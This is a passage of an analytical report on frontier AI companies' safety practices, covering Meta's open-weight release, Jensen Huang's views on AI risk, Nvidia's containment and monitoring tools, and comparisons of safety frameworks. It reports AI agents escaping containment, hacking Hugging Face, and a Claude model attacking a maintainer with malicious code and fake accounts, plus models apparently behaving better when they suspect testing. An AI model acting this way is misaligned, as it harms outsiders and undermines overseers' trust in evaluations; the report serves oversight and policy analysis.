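Defenders of the release can argue that it added little risk. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had been available since July and August. He estimates that before October more than 20 Chinese open models were better than anything from the West. A terrorist who could already download a stronger model would gain little from a weaker one. On this view, Meta mostly gave American businesses and researchers a better domestic model.

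This is the marginal-risk argument, which Meta had already used for Muse Glimmer. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta says it assessed Glimmer's dangers even though the model is too weak to count as a frontier model under the company's framework. Meta found that Glimmer had "strictly lower capabilities than larger open-weight models" and was therefore unlikely to enable new threats.

The argument works well for Glimmer. It scored 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the virologists' average and a startling result for a model that runs on a home computer. But Google's Gemma 4, an open model of about the same size, scored 43.5%. Kimi K3 beat Glimmer on all six biology and chemistry tests for which Meta published comparable results.

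It works less well for Muse Spark Open, because a model can be behind in general ability and ahead in a dangerous subject. The table below adds Meta's July results for Muse Spark 1.1 to the figures for Glimmer and Kimi K3, in per cent:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
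| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 86.5 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry) | 75.2 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (faulty laboratory procedures) | 80.2 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

Muse Spark 1.1 beat Kimi K3 on four of the six tests and practically tied on another. The gaps are mostly small, and Meta may not have tested the two models in exactly the same way. Muse Spark Open may also score differently from 1.1. Still, if Muse Spark Open kept most of the older model's knowledge, Meta could not claim, as it did with Glimmer, that larger open models were better at everything relevant.

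A model that is better at only one step of an attack can matter a great deal, because attackers can use more than one model. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the best existing model gives someone a 60% chance of completing the first, 60% for the second and 10% for the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3.6%. A new model that gives a 40% chance at every step is worse on average. But someone who uses it only for the third step, and the old model for the other two, has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 chance, or 14.4%, which is four times as high.

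Small advances also raise the baseline against which later releases are judged. If a company publishes only models that are no better than existing ones at anything dangerous, the baseline doesn't change. But suppose developers consider a four-point gain on the virology test, the gap between Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1, negligible. Five such releases would take the best open model from 48% to 68%, though each developer could truthfully say it had added only four points.

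Meta's April framework guards against this by leaving existing AI out of the comparison. If Meta kept that rule in the current version, the availability of Kimi K3 should not have lowered Muse Spark Open's risk rating, even if it reassured Meta's executives.

The marginal-risk argument also assumes that one company's release doesn't affect what others release, but developers watch one another closely. Lambert notes that Reflection, an American start-up, and Mistral, a French company, had both announced scores for new models, and that Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company released its own. If each company publishes because its rivals are about to, each can say that holding back alone would be pointless, even though all of them could have waited.

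The timing also gives Meta a partial defence, since some of these models would have come out anyway, and its October release cannot have caused the Chinese releases of July and August. Its effect on the next round is harder to predict. A good American model might push Chinese developers to publish stronger models sooner, or it might take so many of their users that they lose interest in giving models away.

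Lambert adds that people use Western open models far more than Chinese ones with similar performance. This makes little difference to a determined attacker, who can choose whichever model is best. But a popular model attracts more people who retrain it and share the results, so copies that no longer refuse requests may be easier to find. Most of the additional use will be harmless or valuable, and defenders will benefit from it too.

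### What Meta's choices suggest about its view of risk

Meta seems willing to publish a model once it has something better to sell and comparable open models already exist. When it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the model was ten weeks old, and Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder. On 12 October, Constantin described Meta's practice as open for its small model and closed for its flagship, but three days later Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters, so size was not the deciding factor.

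If Meta had applied a fixed limit on danger, it would probably have made different decisions. It judged that Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 were high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and it could not rule out the same for Wonder. Yet it kept Wonder closed and published a close descendant of the other two. Models with the same rating may differ greatly in danger, and Meta's unpublished tests could show that Muse Spark Open was much safer. On the public evidence, though, the models' commercial value explains Meta's decisions better than their risk ratings do.

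The EU's AI Act was probably not the deciding factor in Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open. Constantin explains that developers of free and open models can avoid some of the documentation the Act requires. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and it is hard to call Muse Spark Open free when its licence requires businesses above a certain revenue to negotiate separate terms. The licence also helps Meta make money from large companies that use the model.

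Meta had commercial motives, but it also delayed an open model for more safety training and accepted a small loss of performance, which it would not have done if it thought the risk was imaginary. Meta appears to believe that the risk is real but manageable, and to judge it mainly by comparison with other available models. That is close to Zuckerberg's view that wide access is usually safer than restriction. But he also wrote in August that biological risk calls for "additional humility", and Meta has not answered the most important question about Muse Spark Open, which is about biology.

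Wonder may provide a clearer test. If Chinese open models catch up with it, Meta will have less commercial reason to keep it closed and a stronger argument that publishing it adds little risk beyond what those models already pose. Wonder will still contain the same knowledge of biology as in October 2026. If Meta then publishes the weights without showing what a retrained copy can do, it will be hard to believe that the high-risk rating was ever the reason Meta kept Wonder closed.

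## Nvidia, whose chief executive rejects warnings of catastrophe

Nvidia publishes AI models, as Meta does, but most of its influence on AI risk comes from the chips it sells to nearly every developer. By the summer of 2026 its data-centre business was taking in $89 billion a quarter, up 117% from a year earlier, according to Webull. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders warn of catastrophe. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, tells the public and politicians that those leaders are wrong about the danger.

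### From "god AI" to "AGI has arrived"

In November 2023, at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit, Huang predicted that AI would compete with people on a wide range of tests within five years, but he thought anything much more powerful was further off. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that he said on a podcast in January 2026 that an all-powerful "god AI" was not coming "next week". He also said he did not want such a system, and called the idea of one gigantic company or country having it "super unhelpful".

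On 6 September 2026, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on its model GPT-6 Astra. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though Huang gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the pace of AI the same day. Pachocki argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

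Twelve days later CBS News broadcast Huang's claim that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. This is consistent with his post, because AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence. But anyone who had been calm because powerful AI was far away should have become less calm when it arrived, whereas Huang became more certain that AI would not cause a catastrophe. In December 2025 he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*). In the same interview he said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives, and he gave no direct answer about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity (TechSpot). By the following spring he was calling that estimate "ridiculous".

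Huang was presumably speaking loosely when he said zero, since no evidence could change the mind of someone who really meant it. Someone who instead put the probability at one in a thousand should raise it to about 5% after seeing evidence that is 50 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Huang had been more careful a few weeks earlier. Donald Trump phoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that Huang did not adopt the word. He said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The first remark is a fair complaint about the evidence, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but it does not show that the chance is zero.

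### The browser argument

Huang is confident mainly because he believes engineers can contain AI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation from an interview in London in October 2026. In the early days of the web, clicking on a page could infect a computer with a virus, so browser makers isolated each site from the rest of the machine. Huang wants developers to isolate AI agents in the same way, and he called the technology "completely in our control".

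Nvidia sells tools for containing AI agents. On 28 September it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*), which has two parts. OpenShell isolates an agent and limits its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate Nvidia processor and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to escape. The separate processor is a good idea because an agent that took over the main computer would not automatically control Sentry. Nvidia said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which is plausible. Strict network limits should also have stopped Meta's model, which got out through an internet connection that a contractor had left open.

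But browsers are a less comforting example than Huang suggests. Hackers still find ways out of them every year, and a model that is good at finding software flaws could look for flaws in its own container. An agent also needs permissions to be useful. If a company lets it move money or write the code for the next model, it can do harm without escaping. Containment does even less about biological weapons, since a model can explain how to make one in an ordinary chat. And a person who downloads a model's weights can run them at home without a container.

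Huang also says that AI will do the monitoring. "So we should accelerate AI technology," he told Bloomberg in October, in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). Better monitors would help, but faster progress also produces more capable agents to monitor. His argument therefore works only if the monitors improve faster than the agents, and he gave no reason to expect that.

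### Fear as the greater danger

Huang also argues that the warnings do more harm than AI will. In January 2026 he said that when 90% of the message is about the end of the world, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer (*Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'*). Asked about Anthropic at Nvidia's own conference in March, he said more gently that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)). In July he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that frightening workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). In September he told G20 ministers that being left behind was "the single worst outcome" (The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*).

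Huang is right that investment can pay for safety work. But fear also leads companies to fund it, and Nvidia launched its safety platform after a summer of alarming incidents. His ranking, like Zuckerberg's, makes sense only if the catastrophe is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

### Motives, and the replies

In June 2025, at a technology fair in Paris, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says. He accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this and called the accusation an outrageous lie. In the spring of 2026, Huang said that some chief executives had a "God complex" (Ma, 2026). In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

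He made the accusation again on 10 September at a Goldman Sachs conference, where he attributed the surge of talk about cybersecurity to companies with new security products coming and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports this alongside a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt."

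In October Huang said that people who believe AI could end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". Coxon had done so a month earlier. Those who stay usually answer that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful companies should be among the leaders. That argument is consistent with believing in the danger, although every lab can use it as an excuse to join the race. It is also hard to accuse Geoffrey Hinton of self-interest, because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

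### The risks Huang accepts

Huang does think AI can cause harm. He told Fortune that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents, whereas Sam Altman had said the world may have to put up with some. In September Huang said "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, and spoke of civil and criminal liability for rogue agents (Roach, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, 2026). On 2 December he called for agents to have minimum permissions, continuous monitoring and adversarial tests before release (EconoTimes, *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C*, 2026).

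Nvidia is also giving British universities computing time worth $250 million over five years for research on safeguards and the control of agents. That is $50 million a year, about what its data-centre business takes in every 75 minutes, but a large sum for academic researchers. Huang therefore takes accidents with current agents seriously, but he rejects the idea that the same failures could become permanent once agents are much more capable.

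### Nvidia's risk assessment

Nvidia set out its own rules in a document that has applied since August 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts it among twelve such policies. It differs from Meta's framework in several ways:

| | Nvidia, August 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More capable than the most advanced models in existence | Includes models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
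| Hazards | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; mass discrimination | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
| Limits | None fixed | Three risk thresholds, with example test scores |
| Approval of the riskiest models | An independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee | The Chief AI Officer, who also runs model development |

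Nvidia first grades each product from 1 to 5 on its use, its abilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes its overall grade. Engineers document the results for the lower grades, a business unit leader must approve a product at grade 4, and the committee must approve one at grade 5. The grade 5 rule is better than Meta's on paper, because the committee has no product of its own to launch.

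Nvidia then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. The formula uses duration and speed of onset to represent severity, so it does not measure how many people a hazard would harm. The closest it comes is "localized", one of the grades for predictability.

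This formula can rank minor faults above catastrophes. Suppose a model might help someone start a pandemic. The probability is very low (1), the harm is permanent (2) with a rapid onset (1), and the misuse is hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score is 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2), or 9. A chatbot that often gives the wrong opening hours might get 4 for frequency, 1 for an intermittent fault, 2 for instantaneous onset, and 1 for each of the other two factors. Its score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 1), or 24. No hazard in the lowest frequency band can score above 16, even if it would kill everyone. Nvidia writes that comparisons between risks matter more than exact scores, but the formula does worst at those comparisons.

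In its worked example, Nvidia gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula cannot produce (the nearest possible score is 48). It then reduces the score to 5 by blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and watermarking its output. Users who download the model can avoid the first two measures and often the third. Nvidia acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce the risks of a downloadable model.

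Besides the scores, Nvidia promises to test frontier models against extreme scenarios, restrict access to their weights before release, and consider deleting a dangerous model as a last resort. Its risk teams have the authority to intervene in development. But Nvidia names no level of danger at which it must stop, although it signed the Seoul commitments, whose main promise was to name one. It also leaves out loss of control, apart from advice to limit autonomy and keep people involved in high-stakes decisions. Several of its suggested tests are far too easy for the purpose, including ARC, a set of school science questions that Nvidia says developers could adapt to detect unintended abilities.

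*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A regulator would find it hard to show that Nvidia had broken its own framework.

### The Nemotron models

Nvidia says in the same document that it is not developing any frontier models. But in March 2026 it boasted of being "at the frontier" with its open models, according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*. Both statements can be true, because the document uses "frontier" only for a model better than all others.

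The general-purpose models in this collection are called Nemotron, and Nvidia publishes their weights. It added Nemotron 3 Ultra in March and two models in the 3.5 series in October (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*). On 1 December it announced Nemotron 4, built for agents that work for hours. The first version, Super, is due in early 2027 and should generate text up to five times faster than earlier models (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*). Nemotron models have probably not been the most capable ones attackers can download, because Nathan Lambert estimated that many Chinese open models were ahead of everything from the West.

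Nvidia and its partners released a set of safety tests, Model Risk Bench, in late 2026. Scale AI, a data company partly owned by Meta, found that some of the risks had no public test, so it wrote new ones. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that each test pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar legitimate one, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. Scale AI then trained Nvidia's Nemotron model to do better on the tests, using little computing power and without reducing its general abilities. This is useful to businesses that want a safe assistant, but it also suggests that someone else could make the model less safe with similarly little computing power.

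It is unclear whether Nvidia applied its risk document to Nemotron. Read literally, the document puts the models in the top grade, which covers a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" and agents that act without a user's approval. The ethics committee would then have had to approve each release. But Nvidia also lists text generation under grade 2, where engineers need only document their results. Nvidia could resolve this by publishing each model's grade and the committee's decision.

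Huang's case for open models is partly about security. After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia complained that closed AI services had hampered the investigation because their safeguards could not distinguish defensive analysis from an attack (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). This is a real drawback of closed models. Open models also suit Nvidia commercially because, as Nolan points out, companies that save money by using them still have to buy the hardware.

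### Export controls, chip tracking and AI laws

Nvidia has opposed most limits on where it can sell chips, often successfully. In January 2025 it attacked a Biden administration rule that would have capped exports to most countries, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. The government had also restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier controls. It lifted those restrictions in July, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says Trump's AI plan will 'fundamentally change' US' position*. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia also opposed a measure that would have given American buyers priority, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill.

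The government became stricter in 2026. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) links the Nemotron 4 announcement to a crackdown on the routes smugglers used to take Nvidia's processors to China.

Huang told Chinese state television in July 2025 that China will advance with or without Nvidia (Geopolitechs (2025)). He argues that export controls therefore mainly reduce America's influence and lose Nvidia customers. In April 2026 a podcast host compared AI to enriched uranium, which countries do not want to send abroad. Huang called this "a lousy and illogical analogy" and preferred dialogue with Chinese researchers and officials (The National (2026)). He is right that chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium. But few suppliers can make either one, and a dangerous project needs a lot of it. Huang has also credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with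 producing the first AGI, which makes it hard for him to argue that the chips make little difference.

His argument about Chinese competition does not depend on dismissing catastrophe, and some people who fear AI also doubt that export controls work. But chip exports can affect catastrophic risk indirectly. In July 2026 the White House's top science official said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to build its Kimi model. Kimi K3's weights then became part of the baseline against which Meta's Muse Spark Open looked less dangerous.

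In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to verify their location. That August, Nvidia's security chief wrote that chips should have no "kill switches" or back doors, because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown but a weaker one to location checks, which need not give anyone control of the chip. By December, with the bill still not law, Nvidia had built location software, but customers could choose whether to use it, so it is of little use against smugglers.

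Huang also opposes most new rules for developers. In December 2025 he said that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt, and days later Trump signed an order to challenge such laws. At the G20 meeting Huang asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave out the "hypothetical, theoretical" kind. He prefers existing law, which can punish a company after it hurts someone. That works for ordinary accidents, but a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest disasters. Victims would also be more likely to sue the developer than the firm that sold it the chips.

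### Salesmanship or conviction

Almost everything Huang says about risk would help Nvidia sell chips. The company invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion of shares in its customers, so it also profits when they grow. Even his concessions would help sales, because Sentry runs on an Nvidia processor. Huang accused the security industry of creating a problem in order to sell products, and eighteen days later Nvidia launched a product for the same problem.

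Huang may still believe what he says. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine techno-optimist. People who spend decades building a chip company are likely to be optimistic about computing. Other executives who profit from AI, such as Amodei and Altman, warn about it, so a financial interest in AI does not determine what an executive will say about it.

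Most of the public evidence does not show which of these readings is right, because a salesman and a sincere optimist would give the same interviews. Remarks from before 2022, when Nvidia earned more from video games than from data centres, would be more useful. So would private messages, or a case in which Huang's stated beliefs cost him money. For example, if he thinks safety is an engineering problem, he has no obvious reason to resist a secure form of location checking, and supporting a mandatory version would suggest he is sincere.

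In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was relaxed about catastrophic risk partly because he thought god-like AI was distant. In September he announced that AGI had arrived, yet he was even more relaxed, now because he thought engineers could contain it. His confidence grew even though he had lost one of his reasons for it, which suggests he may hold the view for reasons other than those he gives. He could do so without lying, since people readily believe what they profit from believing.

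### Why a supplier's opinion matters

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own safety rules and ignore Huang's view on extinction risk when doing so. If Nvidia did nothing more than supply hardware to careful customers, his opinion would matter little.

But a supplier also affects how many developers there are. In the earlier example, five companies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, produced a total risk of about 4.9%. If chip sales allowed five more to reach the same level, the total would rise to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, even if each company's risk stayed the same. Less of that increase would be due to the supplier if the newcomers could have bought similar chips elsewhere. Huang's influence in Washington also matters, because developers' own rules are voluntary unless the law requires them.

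Nvidia could also refuse to supply a reckless company. When Bloomberg asked Huang in October whether he would, he answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." He said he would talk to the company first, and that there was a limit to how far Nvidia should judge its customers. That reluctance is reasonable, since few people would want one chip company to decide who may build AI. But he didn't define unsafe, and the question was not entirely hypothetical. In September, less than two months after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he promised that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were on their way. A refusal would also stop only future deliveries. The customer would keep its existing chips, and Nvidia opposes building in any way to turn them off.

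## Whether leaders' views predict how carefully a company behaves

A leader's opinion of the risk does not determine how carefully a company behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders warn of catastrophe, broadly test more, publish more and hold back more than Meta and Nvidia do. SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until it became part of SpaceX in 2026, does not. It has one of the worst safety records of the large developers, even though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive.

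### Seven companies compared

Much of what follows about leaders and outside testing comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July, but not Nvidia or Microsoft.

| Company | Leaders' stated view | Framework | Safety reports | Outside evaluators | Held back or restricted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg: real, but concentrated power is worse | Rewritten April 2026 | Muse Spark's came 20 days late | Apollo Research, Irregular and others; METR pilot | One Llama 2 model, in 2023 | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open |
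| Nvidia | Huang: no chance of the world ending by 2030 | August 2025, no fixed limits | Model cards | Scale AI helped write its tests | Framework allows it | Nemotron |
| SpaceXAI | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Revised June 2026 | Grok 4's came six weeks late | None named for Grok 4.1 | Image editing, after abuse | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Altman: potentially catastrophic, but lately more optimistic | Has one; leaders can override safety advisers | Usually at launch; none for GPT-4.1 | US and UK institutes; embedded assessors | GPT-6.1 Astra | gpt-oss |
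| Anthropic | Amodei: about a 25% chance of catastrophe | Has one; pause pledge weakened February 2026 | Usually at launch | UK institute; embedded METR staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude models stay closed |
| Google | Hassabis: worried; Pichai: missing out may be the bigger risk | Has one; no clear authority to stop a release | Gemini 2.5 Pro's came three weeks late | Apollo Research and others; METR pilot | LaMDA, until 2023 | Gemma |
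| Microsoft | Suleyman: build only what people can contain | February 2025 | Yearly company-wide report | Federal review | VASA-1 | Phi |

A company's leaders may disagree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His boss, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, told the 2025 Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company would stop developing any system that might escape human control. But Microsoft mostly sells models that other companies built, so his promise covers only part of its business.

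Late or missing safety reports are common whatever the leaders believe. Google and SpaceXAI both published late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Open weights don't separate the companies well either, because every company in the table except Anthropic has published some. The companies differ more in how close their open models are to their best ones. Google's Gemma models are far smaller than its flagship Gemini models, while Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, only ten weeks after it launched Muse Spark 1.2, the closed model it is based on.

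Some of the restraint in the table has little to do with catastrophic risk. Microsoft kept VASA-1 private because it can make a photograph of a stranger's face appear to talk. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer the public anything similar until ChatGPT threatened its search business. Its executives cited the danger of false answers and damage to the company's reputation. Google held back because it had plenty to lose from an embarrassing product and little to gain from releasing a chatbot while no rival had one.

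### What the safety scores measure

For the index, seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the companies' written safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

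| Company | Index grade (points out of 4.3) | Written framework (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21 |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | 16 |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18 |
| Nvidia | Not graded | 16 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both comparisons, as one would expect if leaders' beliefs mattered. Among the other companies, framework scores differ little between those whose leaders worry about catastrophic risk and those whose leaders don't. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and Nvidia ties with SpaceXAI. SaferAI credits Meta with describing step by step how a catastrophe might happen, and marks Google down for vague phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The median score of all twelve companies is 18. A company that copied the best practice already in use on every criterion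 would score 54, well above even Anthropic's score.

The framework scores predate the rewritten policies that Anthropic published in February 2026 and Meta in April. They also give a company credit for making a commitment, whether or not it is a good one, so a developer could score well by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach. SaferAI acknowledges that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

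The index covers practice as well as promises, but it relies heavily on what companies disclose. It may also be biased, because the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and several graders hold strong views. One grader, Stuart Russell, argued with LeCun about the coffee robot, and another, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement that Hassabis signed. The graders might judge a company more harshly if its leaders disagree with them. But they gave SpaceXAI a failing grade, even though Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and shares many of its fears.

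The comparison is also partly circular, because one indicator in the grade measures how openly a company's leaders talk about catastrophic risk. A chief executive can therefore raise the company's grade by expressing concern in an interview. The effect is small, since the top four companies would stay in the same order if the institute dropped the whole area that contains this indicator.

The graders gave their lowest marks to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Meta got an F. By this measure, the companies that worry most about losing control of AI have only slightly better plans for preventing that than the others.

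### Musk's warnings and SpaceXAI's record

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He incorporated xAI the same month. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed, and in 2026 he told a jury that AI "could kill us all".

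His company has been much less cautious. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six more weeks to publish the model card, the document in which developers report safety tests, although it had promised in its draft framework to share such results. SaferAI also found that the final framework left out the draft's specific limits on dangerous abilities, and that Grok 4's hacking scores were above those limits. Under the draft, the company would have had to treat the model as dangerous.

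Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and of children. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" that January. xAI, which develops Grok, restricted image editing after an international outcry. The abuse was not a mass-casualty catastrophe, but it was easy to foresee and much easier to prevent than a loss of control over an AI system. A company that fails to prevent such abuse probably has weak safety processes in general.

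Musk's company ranked fourth in the index in December 2025, above Meta (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Meta ranked fourth and Musk's company seventh. The graders found no sign that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The company also did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

SpaceXAI has since improved its written framework. In the version of 30 June, the company promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year but leaves smaller tests at other times optional (xAI, 2026). Models can improve a lot in a year. Meta took six months to go from Muse Spark to Wonder, which came close to the best models in the world.

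SpaceX told prospective investors that Musk would be able to elect a majority of its directors through his special shares, so he cannot blame the board for rejecting cautious plans. If a powerful leader's fear of AI were enough to make a company careful, SpaceXAI should be among the most careful.

A founder who warns about AI but hurries to build it may not believe his own warnings, but fear of AI can also be a reason to hurry. Suppose he thinks that his company, working carefully, would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and that a rival would have a 20% chance. If hurrying raises his company's figure to 15%, he may still prefer to hurry, because he thinks letting the rival win would be more dangerous. His rivals may reason the same way about him. If they are all in fact as careful as he is, the race raises the risk from 10% to 15% whoever wins,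 even though each founder thinks he is reducing it.

The evidence from two smaller developers in the index is mixed. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but Z.ai has published no safety framework and got a D- overall. The French company Mistral fits the pattern better. Its leader, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", and the company came last in the index and has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

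### Incidents at companies that profess concern

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards off and its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

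Claude's attacks are in one way more worrying than the break-in by Meta's model, because Claude apparently had the relevant moral knowledge and attacked anyway, while Meta's model may have mistaken a real company for part of its exercise. Anthropic called Claude's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may overstate their improvement.

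OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month, and Anthropic had disclosed breaches during tests by Irregular, the contractor also involved in Meta's case. Models from all three developers therefore attacked outsiders in 2026, and their leaders' opposing views on catastrophic risk made no obvious difference.

Incident counts are a bad way to compare these companies, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models and let outsiders test them more, so their models have more chances to misbehave where someone will report it. A company that tests little may have no reported incidents because its models' problems went undetected.

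Their retreat from earlier promises is harder to excuse. Anthropic once committed to pausing under set conditions, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what rivals were doing. The index's graders found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable replacement.

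Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, and Anthropic loosened its most important safety promise at about the same time. The company's reasoning has some merit, because if one careful company stops and the others continue, less careful people may build the same systems. But if a leader this worried will not promise to stop alone, his worry is a weak predictor of what the company will do when stopping is expensive.

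### Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether Meta has matched it

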